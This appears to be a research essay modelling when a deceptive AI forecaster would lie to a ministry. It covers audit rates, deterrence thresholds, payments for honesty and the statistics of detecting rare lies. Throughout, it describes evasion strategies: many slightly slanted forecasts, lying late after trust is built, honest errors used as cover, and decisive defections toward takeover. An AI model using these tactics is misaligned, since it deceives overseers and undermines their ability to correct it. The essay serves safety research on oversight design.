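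A model that lies rarely may also be replaced before its cumulative risk of exposure becomes large. In the example with h = 1, c = 0.999 and q = 1%, suppose c reflects a one in 1,000 chance each round that the ministry replaces the model for an unrelated reason. The average model then tells about eight lies in its working life. Audits expose about 8% of such models, and the ministry replaces the other 92% without ever catching them in a lie.

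Galiani and Mettola La Giglia (2026) describe two rival agencies in *Le Bureau des Légendes* that each coerce the same double agent into working for them. The paper concludes that this arrangement must eventually collapse, partly because the risk to the agent's survival compounds. But the double agent has to keep serving both sides, while the ministry's model can answer honestly for months, with no risk of exposure during that time because it hasn't defected.

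Past defections that went unexposed can also weaken deterrence by lowering the model's estimate of q. Suppose the model that thought q equally likely to be 2% or 10% learns that 20 defections by other copies of itself went unexposed. By Bayes' rule, its average estimate falls from 6% to about 3.2%. With L = 1,000 and the 1/g² stakes, its threshold drops from 60 to 32, and its defection rate more than triples.

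*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) raises this possibility in a mathematical study of the July 2026 incident in which AI agents attacked the Hugging Face platform. Its equations leave out learning, but the paper points out that agents who watched others attack for days without consequence would lower their estimate of the risk. Deterrence would then fade unless some detections were real and visible. This gives the ministry a reason to publicise the defections it exposes.

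The stakes may also grow over time. A ministry that has received a year of good rainfall forecasts is more likely to ask about a smelter. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, analyses people who build credibility by giving accurate and valuable information, and describes when they benefit from exploiting it. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who study how governments manage secret sources of intelligence, note that in such models of credibility, trust-building typically comes before exploitation. If the ministry asks higher-stakes questions as its trust grows, the AI model's dishonest answers will tend to come late, after its record has given the ministry good reason to rely on it.

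### Known end dates

In its last round, the model has no future to lose, so V no longer deters it from lying to the ministry, and any gain above zero makes a lie worthwhile. Checking the answer before using it can still block a lie, but it removes the incentive to lie only if exposure is certain.

The problem starts well before the last round, because the model has little to lose when only a few rounds remain. With h = 1, c = 0.999, q = 1% and the same 1/g² stakes, the defection rate rises as follows.

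| Rounds left after this one | Threshold | Defection rate |
|---|---|---|
| No known end | 10.9 | 0.84% |
| 1,000 | 7.8 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 4.0 | 6.3% |
| 100 | 1.9 | 27% |
| 41 or fewer | below 1 | 100% |

A ministry that understood this would ignore the model for the last 42 rounds. But then the round before those becomes the last one that matters, and the model has nothing to lose by lying in that round either. If both sides keep reasoning this way back to the first round, the ministry never listens to the model. Game theorists call this unravelling, and Galiani and Mettola La Giglia give it as one reason their double agents can't last.

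Uncertainty about which round will be the last prevents the unravelling. If every round has the same small chance of being the last, neither side has a known final round to reason back from, and the model behaves as in the first row of the table. The ministry therefore has a reason not to announce a retirement date, though it can't keep the timing entirely secret because developers release new models fairly regularly. A quantitative study by the AI research organisation EleutherAI, on whether people can keep control of advanced AI, assumes a major release about every six months.

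*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) shows that honesty can fail even before the last round. In the paper's game, an AI agent knows whether it is likely to succeed at a task and reports high or low confidence. A user then decides whether to pay the agent to do the task. Some agents always report truthfully, while strategic agents want as many fees as possible. In the last round, if the user relies on high-confidence reports, every strategic agent reports high confidence.

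With two periods, fully honest reporting isn't an equilibrium in the first one either. If the user believed that all reports were honest, she would blame failures on bad luck, so a strategic agent could exaggerate without hurting its reputation for honesty. The more the user trusts the agent, the less she learns from a failure. In the ministry example, this means that trust lowers the odds of detection. But Arghal and colleagues' user can only observe whether tasks succeed and refuse to delegate, while the ministry can hire an economist to examine the forecast itself and so has a better chance of distinguishing a lie from bad luck.

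### If the model can't tell which questions matter

The threshold rule requires the model to know G before it answers. If it can't tell important questions from unimportant ones, it treats every question as worth the average gain, which is 2 with the 1/g² stakes. A threshold of 10 then deters every lie. But if the threshold is 1.5, the model lies on every question, whereas a model that knew the stakes would lie on about 44% of them. The model's ignorance therefore helps the ministry when the threshold is above the average gain and hurts it when the threshold is below.

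A model with partial knowledge lies on questions that look important to it. Some of these will turn out to be trivial, and it will answer some important ones honestly because it doesn't recognize them. Carlsmith suggests that overseers could make scheming less worthwhile by making real opportunities harder to tell from traps.

Experiments give some support to the idea that stakes matter. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave language models dilemmas in which honesty led to a loss, such as missing out on a raise of $1,000 to $100,000 by admitting that a teammate had done the work. When the models had to answer immediately, they favoured the honest option about 80% of the time, and tended to favour it less as the loss grew. But the loss fell on the person in the story, so the experiment doesn't show how honest the models would be when a goal of their own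 was at stake.

The same experiment is also evidence against a fixed threshold. When Yuan and colleagues reworded a dilemma without changing its meaning, deceptive answers changed to honest ones much more often than the reverse. A model that compared G with qL would give the same answer to both versions. At least in these tests, many dishonest choices seem to have depended on wording as well as stakes.

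*DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception by AI agents, found that incentives raised deception more than any other condition in eight of nine models on tasks that required tools. Pressure had the least effect on all seven models from outside the DeepSeek family. In *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), which covers software development, pressure had a larger effect than rewards. The rate of active deception was about 50% with no inducement, 56% with a reward and 68% under pressure. One model, GLM-5.2, deceived less when offered a reward. Deception was common in these tests, but they were built to study it, and the rates may be much lower in ordinary use. Still, the results suggest that an overseer shouldn't assume deception is rare.

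### Many small falsehoods

The model might also gain more from slightly distorting many answers than from telling a few large lies. For example, it could make each copper forecast a little too optimistic. An auditor who would recognise a plainly false smelter forecast might mistake a 2% overestimate for an ordinary error. The auditor would then be much less likely to detect small falsehoods, so the threshold for them would also be much lower.

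Suppose the ministry audits 1.25% of answers, and an audit exposes 80% of large lies but only 1% of small ones. The chance of being caught is then 1% for a large lie and 0.0125% for a small one. With L = 1,000, a large lie is worth telling only if it gains the model more than 10, and a small one only if it gains more than 0.125. If the model tells ten large lies in 1,000 answers, with an average gain of 20, it gains 200. If it could instead tell a small lie in each of the 1,000 answers for a gain of 0.5 each, it would gain up to 500, with about a 12% chance that an audit exposes at least one of them.

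When Arghal and colleagues had a language model play the agent in their game and told it the true probability of success, it often reported falsely, claiming high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. The agent in their game earns the same fee for every task, so the temptation to report falsely varies little between tasks, and unequal stakes can't make false reports rare. They calculated that the model's reporting destroyed 68% of the benefit of having an agent to delegate to. Most of that loss came from information missing from the reports, which even a user who understood the agent's incentives couldn't recover.

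Small acts can also add up by influencing later models. Where this happens, the frequency of misbehaviour matters even if each act does little harm. EleutherAI considers AI systems that help to build their successors. It measures cooperation task by task, because calling a model that misbehaves 5% of the time either cooperative or uncooperative would lose important information. In its central estimate, the uncooperative share of AI work starts at 5% and settles at about 25%, because uncooperative work tends to produce more of the same. The calculation assumes that all misbehaviour can spread this way, which EleutherAI says is not true today, and it doesn't represent any single model's decision to lie.

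The ministry needs a different kind of check for small falsehoods, because an economist who examines one slightly optimistic forecast has no good reason to call it a lie. If the ministry compares several hundred forecasts with what happened, honest errors should fall on both sides of the truth, while a model that slants its answers to increase the copper supply will tend to err in the direction that helps it do so.

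## What a model stands to lose, and defections no penalty deters

So far L has been either a number chosen for the example or what staying in use is worth to the model. A language model can't be fined like a tax evader or imprisoned like a burglar, so what it can lose depends on its goal.

### What exposure can cost

The most direct response to an exposed lie is to retrain the model until its copper goal is gone. Retraining is a loss for a model whose goal extends past that point and depends on what the model does afterwards. If the model wants as much copper as possible over the next fifty years, for example, that goal loses all the help the model would have given it. But a model that wants a high rating for today's answer loses nothing if the retraining starts tomorrow.

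Withdrawing the model ends its influence. If the ministry has no other forecaster, withdrawal can harm the copper goal less than retraining, because a retrained model would stay in service and warn against unprofitable smelters. A model whose only goal is to remain in service loses everything if it is withdrawn but may lose nothing if it is retrained. The ministry therefore needs to know the model's goal to tell which penalty is heavier.

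The ministry could also keep the model and check it more closely. False alarms aside, a model loses from this only if it would have lied again. Suppose that, in the earlier example where an honest round is worth 1, c = 0.999, q = 1%, and the share of outputs with a gain above g is 1/g², the ministry responds to one exposure by checking so thoroughly that no further lie is worthwhile. An exposed model then loses the gains from its future lies, worth about 316, but keeps its honest rounds, worth 1,000. It therefore lies when the gain exceeds about 3.2, which happens on about 10% of questions, compared with 0.84% when exposure leads to withdrawal.

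Finally, a lie by one copy of a model is evidence about every copy that shares its weights. Suppose fifty ministries each use a copy, and all would withdraw theirs after a single exposure. If each copy's future is worth 1,000 and q is 1%, the threshold for a lone lie rises from 10 to 500 for a model whose goal is to increase copper anywhere in the world. If the model's goal covers only the results of its own conversations, losing the other 49 copies doesn't count, and the threshold stays at 10.

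If the ministries act only at the end of the year, this shared penalty has the same weakness as one penalty for several lies. After 1,000 lies by other copies, another lie adds only about 0.02 to the expected loss.

### Whether good behaviour protects the goal

Retraining is a loss only if the goal would otherwise have survived. Carlsmith examines this assumption as part of what he calls the classic goal-guarding story, which explains why a model might perform well in training to protect its goal. The story has three premises:

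- A model with a long-term goal usually promotes it if agents that pursue the same goal survive and have power in the future.
- If the model performs well in training, the goals that survive will be ones it would want to see promoted. If it doesn't, it will like the surviving goals less.
- The surviving goals will later have enough power, with a high enough probability, to make playing along worthwhile.

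Carlsmith finds it plausible that a model benefits from successors that share its goal, and spends most of his effort on the other two premises.

In the extreme version of the claim about survival, the goal stops changing once the model sets out to perform well. The goal already leads the model to seek high scores, so training only has to improve the model's skill. Carlsmith thinks this works best if goals and skills are separate. If they are tangled together, improving one changes the other, as with the man who might come to care about bricks. The change could also be partial. If a similar machine made an animal rights activist better at factory farming, she might become less sensitive to the animals around her but still donate her wages to animal charities.

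Katja Grace pointed out a further problem to Carlsmith. If a model behaves well for the sake of copper later, it would behave equally well for the sake of staples later. Training wouldn't favor one goal over the other, so the goal could drift. A copper model that expected to become a staples model would have no reason to behave well. But the staples model would face the same problem, so it wouldn't behave well either, and training then wouldn't favor it. Carlsmith doesn't fully resolve this circularity. He guesses that a model that knew its goal would drift this way wouldn't try to protect that goal.

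A looser version of the claim allows the goal to change somewhat. If training turns a paperclip maximiser into a maximiser of blue paperclips, the new model has to use some resources on paint, but it still makes paperclips, which was the original model's goal. Carlsmith is unsure how large such changes would be. He suspects that under strong training pressure, a goal that keeps changing would change a lot, until it reached whatever form gets the highest scores.

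Deterrence depends on the difference between how much of its goal a model keeps by behaving well and how much it keeps after exposure. Suppose an intact goal is worth 1,000 to the model. If good behaviour preserves the goal completely and retraining after exposure destroys it, this difference, L, is 1,000, and at q = 1% the threshold is 10. But if further training would reduce the goal's value to 600 even when the model behaves well, and retraining after exposure would leave 400, L is only 200. The threshold then falls to 2 and, with the same stakes, the defection rate rises from 1% to 25%.

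If the doubts about goal-guarding are right, training is less likely to produce a model that hides its goal, but any such model that does arise has less reason, though still some, to stay honest. Carlsmith notes that someone trapped in his brick-stacking experiment might expect to lose most of their altruism and still keep stacking, because a failed escape would change them even more.

A conditionally honest model satisfies the premise about future power more easily than the schemers Carlsmith has in mind. He concentrates on models that wait until they can escape human control. He also considers models that would be content for their goals to reach later training, such as a curious model that hopes for better problems, but he doubts that later training often offers much more than the present does. The ministry's model doesn't need to escape, because a false answer to one valuable question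 can be enough to get what it wants.

### Models with little left to lose

A goal can survive one round of training and still be absent from later models. Carlsmith imagines three generations of a model, trained a year apart, of which only the last could escape. Even if the first model protects its own goal perfectly, the last comes from a different training run. The first model has a reason to wait only if it can influence its successors or if they are likely to share its goal anyway.

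The same applies to a forecaster that the ministry will replace in six months. Its own position will be worth little by then, for the same reasons that known end dates are a problem. But if its successor will probably share its copper goal, exposure could still set back that goal, because the developer might discover it and remove it from the whole line of models.

*Making deals with early schemers* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives reasons to expect a model's successors to have different goals. If many goals are compatible with good performance, two training runs may well produce different ones, and developers could change the training data to make this more likely. Changing the data makes it harder for one generation to work on behalf of the next, but it also reduces what the current generation can lose. An overseer who does this should therefore expect to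 need more audits towards the end of each model's service.

Timing also matters within a single model's life. Carlsmith describes a model that wants gold coins over the next six months but can't escape for at least a year, so it has no reason to scheme for an escape. An audit can likewise come too late to deter a lie. If the economist rechecks the smelter forecast after a year, a model that cares only about the next six months has nothing to fear from the result, however likely the audit is. Such a model also wouldn't care about copper that a smelter will produce in three years, so any lie it told would be for a more immediate gain.

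In the extreme case, a model cares only about its score on the current task. Suppose a grader gives 1 for a convincing false answer, 0.8 for an honest one and 0 for a falsehood that an audit exposes. Lying then gains the model 0.2 if it goes undetected and loses it 0.8 if it is exposed. If the audit comes before the grade, lying raises the model's expected score only when q is below 20%. If the audit comes afterwards, no q deters the model, because the audit can't change the score. An overseer should therefore check answers before rewarding them, and make sure that an honest answer gets a good score even when it is unwelcome.

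A model with a modest long-term goal can end up in the same position. If its only goal is one particular smelter, then once the furnaces are running, the ministry can set back that goal only by stopping the smelter, not by withdrawing the model, retraining it or distrusting all its copies. A model whose goal is ever more copper always has more to lose, so it is easier to deter from an ordinary lie.

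### Paying for honesty

The overseer can also give the model something to lose. If the ministry promises a payment for honest service, to be cancelled if the model is exposed, the promise adds more to L the likelier the model thinks it is to be paid. Suppose L is 200 and q is 1%, which puts the threshold at 2, and the ministry offers something worth 1,000 to the model. If the model thinks it has a 10% chance of ever being paid, L rises to 300 and the threshold to 3. If it thinks the chance is 90%, L rises to 1,100 and the threshold to 11. With the same stakes as before, the defection rate is 25% without the offer, 11% when the model puts its chance of being paid at 10%, and 0.8% when it puts it at 90%.

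Redwood Research proposes a deal of this kind for misaligned models that are too weak to have a good chance of taking over. The developer would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the model's interests. In return, the model would show how it is misaligned, stop sabotaging safety work and report problems it knows about. Most of the money would stay in escrow, perhaps for years, until people had better tools for judging whether the model had complied.

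Delayed payment deters lying better than ordinary payment because a lie that today's economist would miss might be obvious to a better auditor in ten years, so the model is more likely to be caught before the money leaves escrow. This works only on a model that values payment ten years from now. Redwood Research expects such deals to suit models whose goals take fairly few resources to satisfy, and models that want as much as possible but have very little chance of getting it by themselves.

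Rewards for confession are harder to get right, because a confession brings on the loss that the model was trying to avoid. Suppose a model has already lied, would lose 1,000 if the ministry found out, and has an 8% chance of exposure over the rest of its working life. Its expected loss is 80 if it stays silent and 1,000 if it confesses, so the ministry would have to offer at least 920. The ministry could offer much less if it responded to confessions by checking the model more closely instead of withdrawing it.

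A generous reward could also encourage the behaviour it is meant to uncover. *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* (*Transformer*, 2026) gives the example of a developer who offers $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming. A model might decide to scheme, keep the evidence and sell it. The ministry can reduce this risk by paying only for lies told before it announced the offer, or by ensuring that a model that lies and confesses ends up worse off than one that was honest throughout.

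There is little evidence so far on whether payments work. Transformer describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who works on model welfare at the AI company Anthropic, gave the company's model Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks instead of deceiving the experimenters. Some versions of the offer included a donation of up to $4,000 to causes the model chose. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid. But the money changed its behaviour no more than an offer to take its objections to Fish, so a model accepting a deal doesn't show that the payment persuaded it.

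### Why the model may not believe the offer

Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* lists several good reasons for models to doubt such promises. Developers regularly put models in invented situations to see how they behave. A model usually can't tell whether it is talking to its developer or an impostor. No law stops anyone from defrauding an AI system, and developers select the information it learns from.

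These doubts can reinforce themselves. For any genuine offer, a developer might be able to construct a fake one that costs less and that the model can't tell from the real one. If both offers produce the same behaviour, a developer who cares only about cost will choose the fake. A model that understands this won't believe either offer, so even a sincere developer can't get honesty by offering something in return.

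The weakest step in this argument is the assumption that faking takes little effort and carries little risk. A convincing fake has to be consistent with everything else the model knows, and later models may learn that the developer cheated an earlier one. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* argues that a model that does AI research inside a company would be good at judging what the company could fake. But it also acknowledges that developers can already implant false beliefs in models reasonably well, and that this may not get harder as models grow. The sceptical argument therefore seems hard to dismiss for now.

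Forethought, which studies how to prepare for advanced AI, proposes that developers adopt a public honesty policy. They would reserve a pair of markers for statements that they promise are true, and filter those markers out of everything that users write. They would also promise not to make deceptive offers of cooperation to models that don't know about the policy. The main drawback is for research, since some experiments on how models behave depend on deceiving them. Developers would also commit to keeping the weights of every model they have deployed, so that they can compensate the models later. Preserving the weights makes promises easier to keep, but it also makes withdrawal less final, which could slightly reduce L.

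*A taxonomy of barriers* favours quick, irreversible payments that the model can verify, because they require less trust than promises about the distant future. But the model can't lose a payment it has already received, so that payment no longer works as a deterrent. The ministry could instead pay in small instalments, so that the model learns from experience that the money arrives and always has the next instalment to lose.

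### The ceiling on deterrence

Whatever L includes, it can't exceed the total of what the model has and what it believes it will get. When checks come after use, even certain detection won't deter a lie whose gain is above that total. In the example with withdrawal, if exposure were certain, the threshold would be 1,000, and with the 1/g² stakes one output in a million would exceed it. At 1,000 questions a year, the ministry's model would meet such a question about once in 1,000 years. A model that answers a million questions a day would meet about one a day.

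Checking answers before they are used raises this ceiling, but the auditor's odds of detecting a lie still limit it. With L = 1,000, an auditor who checks every answer and misses one lie in a hundred can't deter a lie that would gain the model more than 99,000.

Trusting the model with more work doesn't necessarily deter lying. It raises the value of staying in use, and so raises L, but it also brings questions on which the model would gain more by lying.

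### When success removes the punisher

A decisive defection is one whose success leaves the overseer unable to correct or punish the model. Suppose a false answer persuades the ministry to give up its power to retrain or withdraw the model. A later audit may expose the lie, but nobody can act on it. For such a lie, q counts only checks that come in time to stop it.

The gain is also larger than for an ordinary lie, because success frees the model from all later audits. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that could make a dozen paperclips before its developers caught and modified it, or 10⁷⁰ if it took part in a successful takeover. If it values every paperclip equally, even a very small chance of takeover is worth more than the dozen. The prospect of losing a few thousand future paperclips wouldn't deter it either.

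Most goals needn't be that extreme. Carlsmith points out that many people would benefit from a billion dollars but don't try to start a billion-dollar company, since the attempt is costly and usually fails. Suppose a model wants 100 smelters, has no use for more, and expects to get 90 of them through honest work. A decisive defection can gain it at most 10 more and could lose it the 90. If the check comes in time, a 10% chance of being caught is enough to deter it. So some decisive defections can be deterred, but the ministry would have to know that the goal has a limit and that honest work comes close to reaching it.

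The overseer's main protection against a more ambitious model is that the model's attempt would probably fail. If the model would gain fifty times as much from success as it would lose from failure, it stays honest as long as its chance of success is below about 2%. Audits help keep that chance low, but it rises as the model becomes more capable. Redwood Research limits its proposal to models with no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future, because it expects powerful models with large ambitions to ignore the offer and try to take over. *A taxonomy of barriers* adds that if capabilities improve very quickly, models may soon go from being too weak to need a deal to being too strong to accept one.

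### Where a few errors are affordable

If penalties can't rule out every lie, it matters how much damage a single lie can do. Christiano (2021), in *Low stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. Outcomes then depend on the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

In his formal version, a single decision can do at most ρ damage, training catches up with new decisions after a delay of k, and the system makes T decisions in total. The aim is to do worse than an aligned system by no more than a constant times ρk√T. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the limit on the average shortfall per decision shrinks as T grows. With ρ = 1, k = 10 and a constant of 1, that limit is 0.1 over 10,000 decisions and 0.01 over a million. The guarantee is useful only if ρk, the damage the system can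 do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

In a low-stakes setting the overseer can rely on correction instead of deterrence, so it doesn't matter whether the model has anything to lose. But Christiano's argument assumes a perfect training objective, which would mark down every false answer, and the ministry can train only on the lies its audits expose. The mathematical guarantee also covers only a convenient class of models that excludes neural networks, though Christiano argues neural networks should behave similarly.

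Christiano's definition excludes decisive defections, since it requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people, but it doesn't exclude serious harm. He warns that a situation can deteriorate through a thousand small changes, none of which people understand. Similarly, a slight slant in every copper forecast could mislead the ministry for years.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) builds on this distinction. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular use. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it by reporting false results. The developer trains the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a judge decides which one to reward.

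The argument rests on four claims: training has taught the agent to debate well, an agent that debates well makes mistakes in only a small fraction of cases, continued training keeps that fraction small during use, and the setting can tolerate the mistakes that remain. The error rate counts defections as well as honest mistakes, so the defection rate e can't be higher than the error rate.

To support the claim about tolerance, Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error does as much damage as it can, and then estimate how many bad actions sabotage would require, a number they call Z. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in one run and errs independently on 0.1% of them, or once on average. The chance of sabotage is then about one in nine million if Z is 10, and 63% if Z is 1.

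A conditionally honest model's errors wouldn't be independent, because it lies where lying benefits it. It could make ten errors in one run and none in the next nine, and its average error rate would still be 0.1%. An overseer who relies on this argument therefore needs a limit on errors within each run as well as a low average. Buhl and colleagues raise the related worry that separate runs might coordinate so that their errors add up.

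In a high-stakes setting, the claim about tolerance fails by definition, and the claim about continued training fails because retraining after the first serious error comes too late. Buhl and colleagues don't expect the most dangerous superhuman systems to be low-stakes, and don't think anyone can make a strong argument of this kind with current techniques. Among other things, they hope to check candidate actions before the system carries any out. They expect this to help keep errors rare, but not to make single errors harmless.

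An overseer can sometimes lower the stakes by changing the decision. The ministry could approve the smelter in four stages, with a new forecast before each one, so that no single false answer commits it to the whole project. If each false forecast has a 20% chance of being exposed before the ministry uses it, a model that lies at every stage gets caught 59% of the time. If nearly all of the gain depends on finishing the smelter, the largest gain the ministry can deter rises from a quarter of L to about 1.4 times L. This holds only if the four audits are independent. An economist who accepts the false forecast at the first stage may well accept it again at the next three, so the ministry would do better to hire a different one each time.

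## How many audits it takes to find a rare false answer

An overseer who can afford a few false answers still has to find out how many the model gives. The simplest way is to audit answers at random and count the defections. One random audit exposes a defection with probability e × d, because the answer has to be a defection and the auditor has to recognise it. If the audits are independent, the chance that n of them all come back clean is

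(1 − ed)ⁿ.

If the model lies in 0.1% of its answers and the economist never misses a lie, 1,000 audits have a 37% chance of finding none. The ministry needs about 3,000 audits for a 95% chance of catching at least one lie, and about 6,000 if the economist recognises only half the lies.

Statisticians have a shortcut for this called the rule of three. After n clean audits, the ministry can be 95% confident that ed is below 3/n. (The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.) Dividing that limit by d gives the limit on e. After three thousand clean audits, the limit on e is 0.1% if d is 1 and 0.4% if d is 0.25. If the auditor can't recognise the lies at all, no number of clean audits puts any limit on e.

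| Defection rate (e) | Chance that 3,000 audits are all clean, d = 1 | Same chance, d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 22% |
| 0.03% | 41% | 64% |
| 0.01% | 74% | 86% |
| 0.001% | 97% | 99% |

A clean record is much weaker evidence against rare lying than against frequent lying. Suppose the ministry initially sees a 10% chance that its model is conditionally honest and a 90% chance that it never defects. If a conditionally honest model would lie once in 1,000 answers, 3,000 clean audits with d = 1 reduce the 10% to about 0.5%. If it would lie once in 10,000, the same audits reduce it only to 7.6%.

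At still lower rates, random sampling provides almost no information. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that a sample of n answers will nearly always contain no instance of a behaviour whose probability is far below 1/n, so it can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. That difference hardly matters for a ministry with 1,000 questions a year. But *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) notes that a one-in-a-million behaviour may still occur thousands of times a day in a widely used model. An overseer would need three million clean audits to rule out a rate that high at 95% confidence.

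### Lies told before the first catch

If the ministry audits 1% of outputs, the model must produce 300,000 outputs for the ministry to complete 3,000 audits. At a defection rate of 0.1%, about 300 of those outputs are false. The ministry would need 300 years to ask 300,000 questions, while a model that answers a million questions a day would answer them in about seven hours.

The figure of 300 lies doesn't depend on how often the model lies. It is roughly 3/q, and q here is 1%. A model that lied a tenth as often would need ten times as many outputs to reach a 95% chance of exposure, but it would still have told about 300 lies by then. Only a higher audit rate or a better auditor reduces that number.

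Finding a lie is harder if the ministry cares about a single year. If exactly one of that year's 1,000 answers is a lie, even a perfect auditor has to check 950 of them for a 95% chance of finding it.

Deterrence also makes the remaining lies harder to find. In the earlier example, where the share of outputs with a gain above g is 1/g², raising q from 1% to 10% cut the defection rate from 1% to 0.01%. For a 95% chance of finding at least one lie, a perfect auditor needs about 300 audits when the rate is 1% and about 30,000 when it is 0.01%. So a ministry that audits enough to deter most lies should expect a clean record for a long time, whether or not the model would still lie about a smelter.

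### Honest errors as cover

Most false answers are honest mistakes, but the analysis above treats them all as defections. Suppose the model makes honest mistakes on 2% of questions, and the auditor can tell that an answer is false but not why. Defections then raise the share of false answers from 2% to 2.1%. In 3,000 audits, the ministry would expect about 60 honest mistakes and three defections. But the number of honest mistakes typically varies by about eight between samples of that size, so the auditor wouldn't notice three more false answers.

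To notice the extra 0.1%, the ministry needs about 121,000 audits. That figure is for a test that wrongly accuses an honest model 5% of the time and notices the defections 80% of the time. By the usual normal approximation,

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.001².

This is about 40 times the 3,000 audits that were enough without honest errors, even though the new test misses the defections one time in five instead of one in twenty. The formula divides by the square of the defection rate, so a model that lied half as often would require four times as many audits. Defections are easier to detect when the model makes fewer honest errors. At an honest error rate of 0.5%, about 31,000 audits would be enough.

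The formula also assumes that the ministry knows the honest error rate exactly. If slightly harder questions could raise that rate from 2% to 2.1%, the ministry couldn't attribute a rise of that size to defections, however many answers it audited.

Counting errors is therefore a poor way to find rare lies. The ministry would do better to check each false answer for signs that the model knew the truth and had something to gain. Three thousand audits find only about 63 false answers, so someone can check them all.

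### Most flagged answers are honest

The auditor can also make mistakes when examining answers more closely. Suppose the auditor recognises 90% of defections (d = 0.9) and wrongly marks 1% of honest answers as defections (f = 1%). If the ministry audits 100,000 answers with e = 0.1%, 100 of them are defections, and the auditor flags 90 of those. The auditor also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest answers, so only 90 of the 1,089 flagged answers, or about 8%, are defections.

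If a ministry retrained its model after every flag, eleven of every twelve retrainings would be mistakes, which would weaken the model's incentive to be honest. Even a perfectly honest model would be flagged about 30 times in 3,000 audits.

Even if the audit caught every lie (d = 1), the share of flagged answers that are defections would rise only to 9%. Reducing f, the rate at which honest answers are flagged, instead helps much more, because honest answers are far more common than lies. The share is 47% at f = 0.1% and 90% at f = 0.01%.

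The ministry could get a similar improvement by sending every flagged answer to a second economist. If the second has the same d and f and makes mistakes independently of the first, both would flag 81 defections and 10 honest answers, so 89% of these double flags would be right. But an honest forecast that looks suspicious to one economist will often look suspicious to another for the same reasons, so the second check helps most when it uses different evidence from the first.

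### What a wrong forecast proves

A careful model might say that the smelter has a 90% chance of covering its costs, rather than simply answer yes. If the smelter then loses money, the forecast may still have been honest, since one in ten such forecasts should turn out wrong.

Suppose a lying model would say 90% when its evidence pointed to 20%. The smelter loses money 80% of the time after the lie and 10% of the time after an honest 90% forecast, so a loss multiplies the odds of a lie by eight. If one such forecast in 1,000 is a lie, a loss raises the probability of a lie from 0.1% to about 0.8%, which is too low to justify withdrawing a model.

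The ministry can learn more by scoring many forecasts together. It should use a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting its honest estimate, as Parulekar and Liu (2026) explain in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. A simple one is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. For an event with a true probability of 20%, a forecast of 20% scores 0.16 on average and a forecast of 90% scores 0.65.

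Scoring works well against frequent lies but does little against rare ones. Of 100 honest forecasts at 90%, about 90 should come true, give or take three. If ten of the 100 are instead lies about events with a 20% chance, only about 83 should come true. One such lie in 1,000 forecasts at 90% worsens the average score by about 0.0005, while luck alone moves the average by about 0.008.

It works even better against the slightly slanted copper forecasts described earlier. If honest forecasts typically miss by 10% in either direction, about 155 forecasts are enough to detect a 2% slant with the same 5% and 80% odds as before. But the forecasts have to be fairly independent. If the whole market slumps, a hundred forecasts for the same year will all be too high, and the ministry would learn little more from them than from one.

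### Estimating behaviour too rare to sample

Because random sampling needs so many samples, researchers have looked for ways to estimate rare behaviour from fewer. Wu and Hilton tested such methods on three small language models, with one, two and four layers. For eight kinds of random input, they estimated how often a model would choose a particular next token (a word or part of a word). They found the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, and chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then gave each estimation method the equivalent of 65,536 runs, with which random sampling would usually not have found the token even once.

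Importance sampling did best. It samples from a distribution in which the rare event is more common, then corrects for the difference. If the new distribution makes a particular input 1,000 times as likely, each draw of that input counts as one thousandth of an instance. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values and estimates the probability of rare cases from its tail. It also beat random sampling, and it doesn't need to find an example of the behaviour. But Wu and Hilton acknowledge that single tokens are very different from a reasoned false forecast.

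Parulekar and Liu ran a new method on the same test and found that the existing ones fail in different ways. The importance sampling estimates often fell to zero for the rarest tokens, because the search found no input that produced them. The main extrapolation method tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token, and which method scored best depended on how heavily underestimates were penalized. An overseer who fears a rare disaster may prefer a method that overestimates. An estimate of zero is the most dangerous error, because the overseer can't distinguish it from a clean record.

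In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how likely each test question is to produce the unwanted behaviour, even if it hasn't done so yet. Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few questions with the highest probabilities, and these probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of questions grows. They fit a straight line to the ten highest probabilities, on a suitably transformed scale, and extend it to the size of the deployment.

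Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 questions, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. Across all their misuse tests, the method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. They also tested whether instructions for particular jobs, such as health assistant, would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions. Those forecast probabilities were off by 0.05 on average, though only on multiple-choice questions that the tested model had written.

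The clean-record formula is a special case of one they use. If question i has probability pᵢ of producing the behaviour, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 minus the product of the (1 − pᵢ) terms. When every pᵢ equals p, this is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ for n questions. With 100,000 questions and a probability of one in 100,000 each, the chance is 63%.

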